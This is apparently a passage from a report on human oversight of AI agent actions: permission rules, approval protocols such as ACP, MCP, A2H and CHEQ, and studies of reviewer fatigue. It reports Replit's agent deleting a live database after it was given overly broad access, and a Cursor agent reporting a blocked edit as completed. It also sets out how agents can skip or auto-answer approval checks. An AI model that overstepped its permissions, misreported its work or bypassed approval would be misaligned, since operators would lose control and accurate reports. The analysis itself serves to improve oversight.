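Sometimes even an action's arguments aren't enough to judge its risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes a check before commands that reset a project to its last recorded version. The reset is harmless if the programmer has recorded all recent changes, but otherwise the same command can destroy hours of work.

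A gate that checks each call separately can also miss harm that builds up over many calls. If the shop allows refunds below £30 without approval, forty mistaken refunds of £25 cost it £1,000. CephMaestro's limit of 20 actions would halve the loss, and a limit on the day's total refunds would cap the loss directly. Other harm can't be capped with a simple total, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, where permitted steps together expose confidential data. For such cases, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol suggest rules that use a session's history, such as blocking tools that reach the outside world once the agent has read private data.

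### An experiment with user-written rules

The operator seems the natural person to choose between allow, ask and refuse, since they know what matters and will answer for the result. Yan tested whether rules that people write themselves protect them better than decisions about individual actions.

The 113 participants had no professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and trip planning. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages. Yan calls these seven actions overreach.

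One group of 34 people approved or denied each of the 18 actions. In another group, of 44 people, a language model had already let eight actions through and left the other ten for the participant to decide, including all seven overreaching ones. Before the day began, the remaining 35 people set a rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

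People who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for those who decided every case and 53.9% for those who had help from the model. After statistical adjustment, rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

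Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, they received prompts for 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total that ran to 148.

When prompted, people in this group also approved overreach more readily than the others did. The table gives the percentage of prompts that participants approved for each action.

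| Overreaching action | Decided every case | Model sorted first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
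| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Differences in who saw the prompts could explain only part of this gap. The strictest participants had chosen "never" for some categories, so they saw no prompts for those actions. But "never" rules blocked only 31 overreaching actions. Even if all 31 counted as refusals, the approval rate would be 58%, well above the 40% in the group that decided every case. The airport call, which many people may have welcomed, doesn't explain the gap either, since the rates without it are 61% and 32%.

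Yan did not collect people's reasons, so the cause of the higher approval rate is unknown. People who wrote rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, or they may have taken a prompt as proof that the rules were working. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a design provides.

The preference for "ask" is easier to explain, because three of the four categories contained both necessary and overreaching actions. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport, while an "allow" rule would have permitted both. People had to write the rule before they knew which cases it would cover, so postponing the decision was reasonable.

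Broad categories can't be the whole explanation, however. Every private-data action in the script was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take a similar action, but then chose "ask" for the category. When asked, participants approved 24 of these 56 actions.

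The study has some limitations. Nobody risked real money or privacy, and the three designs differed in more than who wrote the rules. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but among those assigned at random, the shortfall against case-by-case approval was slightly larger, at 25 points.

Yan suggests that an interface should show people which actions an "ask" rule would send to them for approval. It could also propose narrower rules based on earlier decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but still asking about new ones. In the shop, the owner might let the agent cancel identical orders placed within five minutes of each other and have it ask about the rest. The agent could then cancel the kettle order without asking, but would still ask about the lamp.

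### How standing rules widen in use

Yan's participants rarely chose "allow" in advance, but people who work with an agent every day often add permissions as they go. Each prompt interrupts them, and most coding agents offer a button that stops similar prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 21 agent products and found that 15 used approval prompts and 16 let users set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may open. Wang, Li and Tian, who wrote the paper, point out that "always allow" clicks only ever widen those boundaries, with no principled way to narrow them again. They give the example of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025 after an overly broad configuration gave it write access during a development task.

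Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users, although together they come close to the 49.5%.

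A rule that allows an interpreter such as Python lets the agent run any code, including code that deletes files or sends data elsewhere, even though the rule names only one program. Anthropic therefore considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. In the shop, this would be like approving "use the order system" when the agent had asked to cancel one order.

Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic presented these figures to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, and the users are largely programmers, so a shop owner might behave differently. The figures are still worrying. Keeping every prompt wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Anthropic's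 experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that people catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. Anthropic's automated mode now suspends the broadest allow-rules while it is active.

### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

Permissions could also be widened deliberately. Bengio and colleagues propose graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts under close supervision and needs fewer approvals once it has proved reliable. They want developers to base the agent's autonomy on its performance data instead of fixing it in advance. In the shop, the owner might require approval for every cancellation for two months, then let the agent cancel obvious duplicates without asking.

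An agent's record of correct proposals is a better reason to widen a rule than annoyance at the prompts, but it can be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the agent has proposed 200 cancellations without a mistake. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a run would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 1.5%. The record is therefore compatible with three mistakes in every 200 cancellations. That rate may be acceptable for cancelling kettle orders, but not for deleting customer accounts. The calculation also assumes that future orders resemble past ones, and in December far more of the apparent duplicates may be presents.

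Counting correct actions can overstate an agent's reliability. If all 200 of its cancellations were correct only because the owner refused ten bad proposals, the clean record is partly the owner's doing and would not continue without those refusals. Counting approvals is also unreliable, since Yan's participants approved many actions that went beyond the task. A better record would compare each proposal with later evidence of whether it was right, such as whether the customer complained or ordered the item again.

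An agent with a year of good results may also differ in important ways from the version that earned most of them. A new model, tool or set of instructions can change its behaviour, and so can its own memory. Bengio and colleagues describe self-improving agents as a moving target for risk assessment. They cite research from Shanghai AI Lab on agents that improve through experience, which found that particular incidents in an agent's memory made its behaviour less safe.

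Strong evidence that an agent is reliable lowers the estimated chance of a loss but not its size. Under He and Yu's rule, a flawless record wouldn't move an action below the threshold, because the rule depends only on the worst result. An owner who wants to relax approval could start with actions that are cheap and easy to reverse, where a mistake would also provide useful information. The permission should be just as easy to withdraw. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to adjust boundaries in both directions, but the shop could use a simple version, with a rule that expires after a month or as soon as the owner switches to a new model.

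## How an approval request is sent and answered

When a standing rule requires the owner to approve the kettle cancellation, the harness has to deliver the question, hold the call until the owner answers, and recognise the answer. Several standards and proposals define messages for this, so that an agent from one company can reach a person through another company's software. They differ in who writes the question, where the call is held and what counts as an answer.

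### The states of a request

The harness records each proposal as a state machine, which allows only certain changes of state. The record needs a few states besides approved and refused to cover the time between the proposal and the decision.

| State | How the request gets there | What happens to the cancellation of order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has written the call, but the harness has not sent it to anyone | The agent can still correct or withdraw it |
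| Pending | The harness has sent the question to the owner | The harness holds the call, and the agent waits or does other work |
| Approved | The owner agrees | The harness runs it once and returns the result |
| Refused | The owner says no | The harness discards it and tells the agent |
| Changed | The owner lowers the refund to £35 | The harness closes the £40 request and opens one for £35 |
| Expired | The deadline passes without an answer | The harness discards it, and the agent may propose it again after rechecking the order |
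| Cancelled | The owner stops the task, or the agent withdraws the question | The harness discards it, and the agent drops it |

If the harness crashes or receives a reply it can't read, order 1042 stays as it is, because only an approved call can run.

A refusal needs careful wording, because the model uses it to decide what to do next. Under the Model Context Protocol, tools report ordinary failures so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. If a refusal looked like one of these failures, the agent might retry the lamp cancellation with a slightly different refund. The agent software described in Dreadnode's *Prompts & approvals* therefore returns a refusal as a structured result, not an error, and the agent often tries a different approach. This is also risky, because the new approach might be to set the number of lamps to zero. A short reason, such as "she wants both lamps",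 would rule out more of these alternatives than a bare no.

When a request goes unanswered, the harness cannot determine whether the owner is thinking about it, is serving a customer, or never received it. If the harness treated silence as consent, every cancellation would go ahead when the notification service broke, and nobody would know until customers complained. If it treats silence as refusal, the same fault stops all cancellations, which the owner will probably notice within a day. Some real duplicate orders will be packed as a result. An owner who would rather avoid this can write a standing rule that approves cancellation in the clearest cases, and the log will then show that the owner authorized those cancellations.

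Products handle an absent reviewer in different ways. When Dreadnode's agent runs unattended, every approval request is automatically denied, so the agent can get on with something else. A draft extension to the Model Context Protocol for transferring files requires the user's approval before a file is sent, but falls back on the agent's policy when no user is present. This is only as safe as the policy, which has to be written with the user's absence in mind.

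### A permission request in the Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol is a standard for messages between coding agents and the programs, usually code editors, in which people use them. Its developers released a draft of version 2 in July 2026. They expect software that supports only version 1 to remain common for some time (Agent Client Protocol, *ACP v2 Draft*, 2026).

The protocol uses "agent" for the model and its harness together, and "client" for the program that shows the request to a person. The agent sends the request, the client returns an answer, and the agent then runs the call itself. Although the protocol is meant for coding, its version 2 format also fits the shop:

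```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "session/request_permission",
  "params": {
    "sessionId": "shop-afternoon",
    "title": "Cancel a duplicate kettle order?",
    "description": "The customer ordered this kettle four minutes earlier.",
    "subject": {
      "type": "tool_call",
      "toolCall": {
        "toolCallId": "kettle-1",
        "name": "cancel_order",
        "rawInput": { "order": 1042, "refund_gbp": 40 }
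      }
    },
    "options": [
      { "kind": "allow_once", "optionId": "a", "name": "Cancel this order" },
      { "kind": "allow_always", "optionId": "b",
        "name": "Always cancel repeats within five minutes" },
      { "kind": "reject_once", "optionId": "c", "name": "Keep this order" },
      { "kind": "reject_always", "optionId": "d", "name": "Never cancel orders" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The session identifier ties the request to one conversation. The agent writes a title, which is required and which the owner sees first. It can also add a description, for example to give a reason. The subject holds the operation, here a call to the cancellation tool with its two arguments.

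Version 1 had no separate title or description for the prompt. According to benbrandt's *v2 Permission Requests*, a design note for the new version, this encouraged agents to put the question in the tool call's title, which could change how the call appeared elsewhere in the session. Version 2 separates the text for the person from the operation, but the format doesn't ensure that they match. If the agent had mistakenly put order 1024 in the arguments, the title would still read "Cancel a duplicate kettle order?", and an owner who read only the title would approve cancelling a stranger's order. The protocol therefore advises clients to describe the operation from the subject, present the title as the agent's own text, and show commands and file paths in full.

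An agent may also leave the subject out. One of benbrandt's sample requests consists only of the title "Continue with elevated permissions?" A person who agrees to this has not approved any particular action, so no program can check afterwards whether the agent kept to what they approved. There seems to be little reason for an agent ever to send such a request for something as specific as a refund.

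Each option is one of four standard kinds: allow once, allow always, reject once or reject always. If the owner picks an "always" option, the agent stores the decision and determines what it covers and how long it lasts. The client can't determine the scope from the kind, so the agent should state it in the option's name. An option named only "Always allow" could apply to kettles, cancellations or the whole order system.

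The client replies with the identifier of the chosen option, such as "a". The agent must treat the request as not approved if the identifier matches none of the options or if it doesn't understand the type of outcome. Version 1, set out in Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, has only a recommendation for the second case.

The other standard reply is "cancelled". The client sends it when the task has stopped, when the owner closes the prompt without choosing, or when the client rejects the request under its own policy. The agent must not go ahead in any of these cases. This is the right default, but a log of replies won't show whether the owner closed the prompt or never saw it.

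Two states from the table have no direct equivalent in the protocol. The request has no field for a deadline, so the agent has to withdraw it when time runs out. The standard reply also can't carry new arguments, so an owner who wants to refund £35 has to reject the request and explain in the chat, and the agent then sends a new one. This is slower than editing the amount, but it leaves a separate request for the amount the owner approved. Under the protocol, agents should also ask again if a command or its target changes after approval.

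### Questions in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol, the "client" is the software on the user's side, including the harness, and the "server" is the program that provides a tool, such as the shop's order system. A person can step in before a tool call reaches the server or while the call is in progress.

The protocol covers the first of these by recommending that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The July 2026 revision words this as a SHOULD. In internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that developers may depart from if they have good reason, and MAY a free choice. The revision also recommends confirmation prompts and showing the tool's inputs to the user, but it doesn't require any particular way of involving people, so a client without any prompts can still conform. The draft of the next revision, which the maintainers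 plan to publish in March 2027, has the same wording.

A server can also stop partway through a call and put a question to the user. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the steps, which for the kettle would run as follows:

1. The harness calls the cancellation tool with the order number and the refund.
2. The order system finds that it needs a confirmation. It returns a result marked "input required", which contains the question and usually a block of saved state, and the exchange ends.
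3. The harness puts the question to the owner.
4. The harness calls the tool again with the same arguments, the owner's answer and an exact copy of the saved state. The order system checks these and cancels the order.

Before this revision, the server sent its question while the first call was still open. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, explains why this worked on a laptop but broke in large deployments. The connection had to stay open until the person decided, and the answer had to reach the same copy of the server that had sent the question. A network timeout or a routine software update during the wait could destroy the paused call. Now the second call includes the saved state, so any copy of the server can finish the work.

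Caldeira built a demonstration in which an agent tries to delete old user records from a database. The server signs the saved state, which names the database and the script to run. It refuses the deletion if the state is more than five minutes old or the second call has different arguments. The demonstration used only one server, so it didn't test whether another server could handle the second call.

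This arrangement works well when the owner doesn't answer. The order system finishes its reply and does nothing further unless a second call arrives, and the specification forbids servers to assume that one will. The order system therefore has no paused cancellation that could later go through by accident.

*Elicitation*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification on questions to users, distinguishes three replies. "Accept" means the person submitted an answer, "decline" means they explicitly said no, and "cancel" means they dismissed the question without choosing. The server might offer an alternative after a decline and ask again later after a cancel. The Agent Client Protocol also separates explicit rejection from dismissal, but groups dismissal with refusals under the client's policy.

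"Accept" can mislead a careless developer, because it means that the person submitted the form, not that they approved the action. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) gives the example of a form with a yes-or-no field for confirming a deletion. If a person submits the form with the field set to no, the reply is still "accept", so the server has to read the field as well. The specification also lets servers set default values, which clients should fill in beforehand. If a confirmation box were ticked by default, a person who submitted the form in a hurry could approve the action without meaning to.

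### The second call

The approved action runs on a repeated call, and Körbächer points out that this second call starts the tool's code again from the top. Any step before the approval question can therefore run twice. Suppose the order system's developer wrote the tool to issue the refund and then ask whether to cancel the order. The first call refunds £40 and asks the owner about cancelling. When the owner agrees, the second call refunds another £40 before cancelling the order. The developer can prevent this by putting the question before any step that changes something, or by recording which steps are already complete.

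Lost replies cause a similar fault. If the connection drops just after the order system has cancelled the order, the harness gets no confirmation that the second call worked, and may send it again. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Cancelling an order is idempotent, but refunding £40 isn't, because repeating it would refund the customer twice. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites May 2026 guidance in which the US National Security Agency warned that the Model Context Protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency.

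Under the July revision, the saved state should identify the user and the original request and should expire soon, so that nobody can use the kettle approval for the lamp or bring it back next week. Someone could still use an approval twice within these limits, so the server has to keep its own record where an approval must count only once. Körbächer suggests that the saved state include a unique number, which the order system would cross off the first time it appears.

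Some clients can't put questions to users, and a server must not send a client a type of question it hasn't declared support for. Körbächer argues that if the client can't ask the user to confirm a destructive operation, the server should clearly refuse to perform it. Skipping the confirmation to keep the tool working with older clients would remove the safeguard where there may be no other prompt.

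### A2H: finding someone to ask

In both protocols, the question goes to whoever is using the client. In a larger business, the agent might first need to find the right person, such as the one employee who is allowed to approve refunds. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol with a registry that lists each person's role, expertise, contact channels and availability. The agent searches the registry much as it would search for a tool, and software turns its message into buttons in Slack or an email.

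An agent contacts someone when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when the action is on a list of actions that require approval, or when the agent is repeating the same steps or has used up its permitted steps. It then sends one of four kinds of message.

| Message | Does the agent wait? | Expected reply | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Yes, it stops immediately | Allow or deny | May I cancel order 1042? |
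| Clarification | Yes, on this line of work | A choice between options | Is the second lamp a duplicate or a separate purchase? |
| Solicitation | Yes, until the information arrives | Text, a file or data | Please send the supplier's returns form |
| Notification | No | None needed | I have cancelled order 1042 |

Separating requests for permission from requests for clarification seems useful. The owner is more likely to mention the sister if the agent asks an open question about the lamp than if it asks for approval to cancel.

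An agent can wait for an answer in two ways. For permission and urgent clarification, it keeps its session open and checks for a reply, which uses computing resources for as long as it waits. For less urgent matters, it saves its progress and shuts down until the reply restarts it, although an approval can get lost when an agent resumes. Liang and colleagues use the first method for permission because it gives the most consistent results. An owner who takes two hours to answer might reasonably prefer the second method.

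The only test of A2H is one staged scenario. An agent running on GPT-4, a 2023 model, has to repair a shop's checkout service, and an engineer called Bob is available on Slack. The agent finds two configuration files and asks Bob which one to change. Bob picks the live one, and the agent edits it. It then asks permission to restart the live system, and Bob reviews the changes and approves. Liang and colleagues compare this favourably with an agent that communicates only by chat, but they report no measurements for either.

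The scenario also shows a weakness that Liang and colleagues don't discuss. Bob's answer to a clarification request led directly to an edit of a live configuration file, without a permission request for the edit. A question about which of two files to change can easily leave out the option of changing neither. They also don't specify what happens to a permission request that nobody answers.

### CHEQ: signed confirmations

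A person's approval usually passes through the agent's own software before it reaches the tool. In *CHEQ*, Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) wanted a confirmation that didn't depend on the model. In their example, a traveller who wants an economy seat discusses flights with an agent at length, then tells it to go ahead. The agent misreads the conversation and books business class.

Under CHEQ, the airline's server would recognise that the request came from an AI agent and hold the booking. It would send back the address of a confirmation service, which the traveller's own browser opens. After the traveller logs in, the service fetches the booking details, including the flight, date and price, directly from the airline, which signs them digitally. If the traveller agrees, the service adds its own signature and returns the document to the airline, which makes the booking. The agent learns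 the result afterwards.

This solves the problem of a title that doesn't match the operation, because the airline, not the model, writes the description the traveller reads. The signed document would also give the airline evidence of what the traveller approved. In the shop, the order system would send the owner a page about order 1042 and wait for a signed answer, even if the harness had failed to request approval.

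CHEQ works only if the airline knows that an agent is calling, but an agent that works through the traveller's ordinary browser may look just like the traveller. CHEQ also relies on the login to establish who is confirming and does not check that the user is human, so a program with access to the account could confirm its own booking.

Rosenberg and colleagues published CHEQ as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that lapses after six months. It expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard, and the sections meant to define its messages in detail were still empty. Other drafts have since taken up the idea. In *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a named person signs the exact action with a private key, and the signature works only once.

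### Conforming without asking

The Agent Client Protocol permits but does not require an agent to request permission, and clients may allow or reject requests automatically according to the user's settings. Agentic, a programming library that supports the protocol, offers developers three policies: ask someone, approve everything or deny everything. If the client approves everything, an agent would send a correct request for the kettle and receive a correct reply without the owner being told.

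The same is possible with questions from a server in the Model Context Protocol. In the sample code from *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a guide to the protocol's official Ruby library, a function supplies the answers before the program repeats the call. The function might show a form to a person or fill it in itself. The reply contains an action and the form's contents, so the order system can't distinguish between the two.

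Agents can also skip the request. *ACP*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a February 2026 version of Cursor's command-line agent that never sent a permission request through the Agent Client Protocol. The agent blocked a file edit internally and reported the blocked call as completed. Cursor's staff accepted the report and passed it to their developers. The false status was a fault, but the protocol allows an agent never to ask for permission.

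Conformance to either protocol therefore shows that software can exchange approval messages, but not that anyone was asked for approval. An agent that remembers an "always allow" decision doesn't ask again, so a client that receives no request can't tell whether the agent applied a remembered decision or skipped the check.

A developer argued in *Proposal*, a discussion on the Agent Client Protocol's GitHub page, that agents should have to request permission before they write files or run commands. Coding agents can do both directly, so a mistake can do serious damage, and the protocol already has a suitable request format. The developer had also found that the official Python library wrote files and opened terminals without checking for permission. If the protocol required permission, users would not have to find out how each product behaves.

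The reply was that each agent is responsible for handling permission. Agents have their own settings, and many users have deliberately allowed a large number of actions. If the shared library required a request every time, people with automated workflows would get prompts they had already chosen to avoid. Neither side raised a further problem. As long as clients may answer automatically, a compulsory request guarantees only that a message is sent, and irritated users would probably set their clients to approve everything.

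Another participant suggested a compromise: agents needn't ask every time but must declare a permission decision for each high-impact operation. The record would then show whether a policy had allowed an action or nothing had checked it. This looks like the better rule because it adds no prompts, and the shop's accountant could see whether the owner approved the kettle cancellation at ten past four or a standing rule allowed it. But the declaration would still come from the agent's own software, so a faulty harness could record an approval that nobody gave.

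## How well people judge approval requests

Even if the harness delivers a request correctly and a real person answers it, this protects the operator only if that person notices when something is wrong. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, most participants approved a clearly dangerous command.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

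The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a program that decides requests in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap. With one swap per person, we also can't tell whether about 14% of people review carefully or everyone does so about 14% of the time. In the first case, a company could improve reviews by choosing its reviewers well.

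The setting may have lowered the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, so some may have reasoned that a dangerous command couldn't do any harm there. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of the software practitioners surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual.

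Anthropic, which makes the automated reviewer, also doesn't report how many harmless prompts people and the reviewer each blocked in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Excessive blocking probably doesn't explain the software's lead, because it rarely blocked harmless actions in separate tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The lead is also large. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

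Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on the results the next day, accepts that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but points out that the software still missed 11%. A person might be most useful for exactly those commands. Anthropic's figures for the overlap allow a rough estimate:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
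| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through, people blocked 6, or about 5%, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Adding a person to the software would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have blocked about 16 of the 116 if they had caught the software's misses as often as they caught dangerous commands in general, so the commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too.

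This estimate applies to people who answer a long stream of prompts. People who received only the few requests that the software flagged as doubtful, and knew why they were flagged, might do much better, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Why people reject plans more often than single requests

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier figure was 93%. But people reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people think about plans but approve single requests by reflex.

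That may be right, but the 97% is weak evidence for it, because most individual requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and a language model classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. The calls came from many products besides Claude Code, but if the share is similar there, a perfectly attentive reviewer who refused only the irreversible actions would approve more than 99% of requests. To distinguish this reviewer from one who never looks, a test must include a request known to be dangerous, as the experiment did.

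A person may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. The shop's owner might turn down a sensible plan for emailing customers because she would rather phone them. The same study gives some indirect support for this. When people interrupted Claude Code, their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is useful but which few would call preventing harm.

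Timing and wording probably also matter. A plan usually arrives in ordinary sentences while the person is still thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt arrives in the middle of the work and often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Anthropic's rejection rates don't distinguish between these explanations, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they spot the dangerous ones.

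### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention caused by answering many approval requests. The problem is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 research by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent boxes out of habit when the boxes resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues reported that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they install an app. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 work on browser warnings was more encouraging, because it found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. Agents make the problem worse because a coding agent can ask for dozens or hundreds of decisions in a day.

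Code review gives some evidence of how attention changes over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents proposed to open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

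Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since a reviewer with good reasons to trust an agent could still inspect its work just as closely. But the agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. The code may have improved, leaving reviewers less to comment on and good reason to approve more.

Experienced users also supervise differently. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be better supervision for a long coding task, but it's less useful when an action is quick and hard to reverse. An owner who watches the shop's agent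 issue a £40 refund sees it only after the money has gone.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Many look at a single detail, such as the file the request names (32%) or the command or title (25%), although a title the agent wrote may not match the operation.

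How carefully people check a request depends mostly on the kind of action and whether they expected it. About 77% check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain wider system privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. These rules of thumb are sensible, but they are better at catching obvious dangers. The proposal to cancel the lamp order looked routine, so an owner who hadn't taken the customer's phone call would have had no reason to check it more carefully.

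In the survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% ruled out email or other personal information, and 56% ruled out administrator rights. An automatic refusal suits these cases better than a prompt, because software can apply it every time without the fatigue that affects people reviewing requests.

A third of participants said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the real share is higher. One interviewee began by worrying about permissions but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, expected to read nothing and just test the result. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns a person's preferences from past approvals. If the shop's owner approves thirty cancellations in a row during the Christmas rush, the software could conclude that she wants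 every cancellation approved, when she was just too busy to check them.

The survey relied on volunteers from professional networks and online forums, who may care more about permissions than most people do. Its results were also self-reported. About 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but testers in a different group blocked only one in seven dangerous commands. Although the groups were different, the gap suggests that self-reports are not a reliable measure of how well people judge requests.

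### What a reviewer can see

People make bad approvals through inattention, but also because some prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

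Hossain and colleagues measured how much it helps to give people better information. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
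| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around consequences may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People also made more effort. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 with the short description to 43 with the consequences. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fullest screens.

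Even with only a short description, these volunteers blocked 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, even though Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous. This is most likely because they had come to review requests and half the requests were bad. In Yan's study, where bad requests were also common, people who decided each case blocked more than half of the bad ones. The shop's owner might see one bad proposal in a hundred, so the rates from these two studies probably overstate how well she would do.

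Wrong refusals also matter more when bad requests are rare. Suppose the owner gets 100 requests, one of them bad. Going by the table, with the fullest screen instead of the shortest, she would catch about 0.3 more bad requests and refuse about 6 more good ones. She would probably be less suspicious than the volunteers and so refuse fewer good requests, but she might also catch fewer bad ones.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

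Reviewers can also miss things because they see only what the agent is looking at. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share the visitor's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched a recording of the agent at work and could pause it or abandon the task.

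Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that people avoided the manipulation more often with the agent in only ten. They avoided it equally often in four tasks, where everyone avoided it with or without the agent, and less often in two. Some of the ten gains were large, such as the rise in avoidance from 33% to 80% when the box was ticked in advance.

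Much of this came from caution. Participants often abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided the trap without noticing it. Participants lost nothing by stopping, but a shop owner who avoided traps by stopping every odd-looking task would have to do the work herself.

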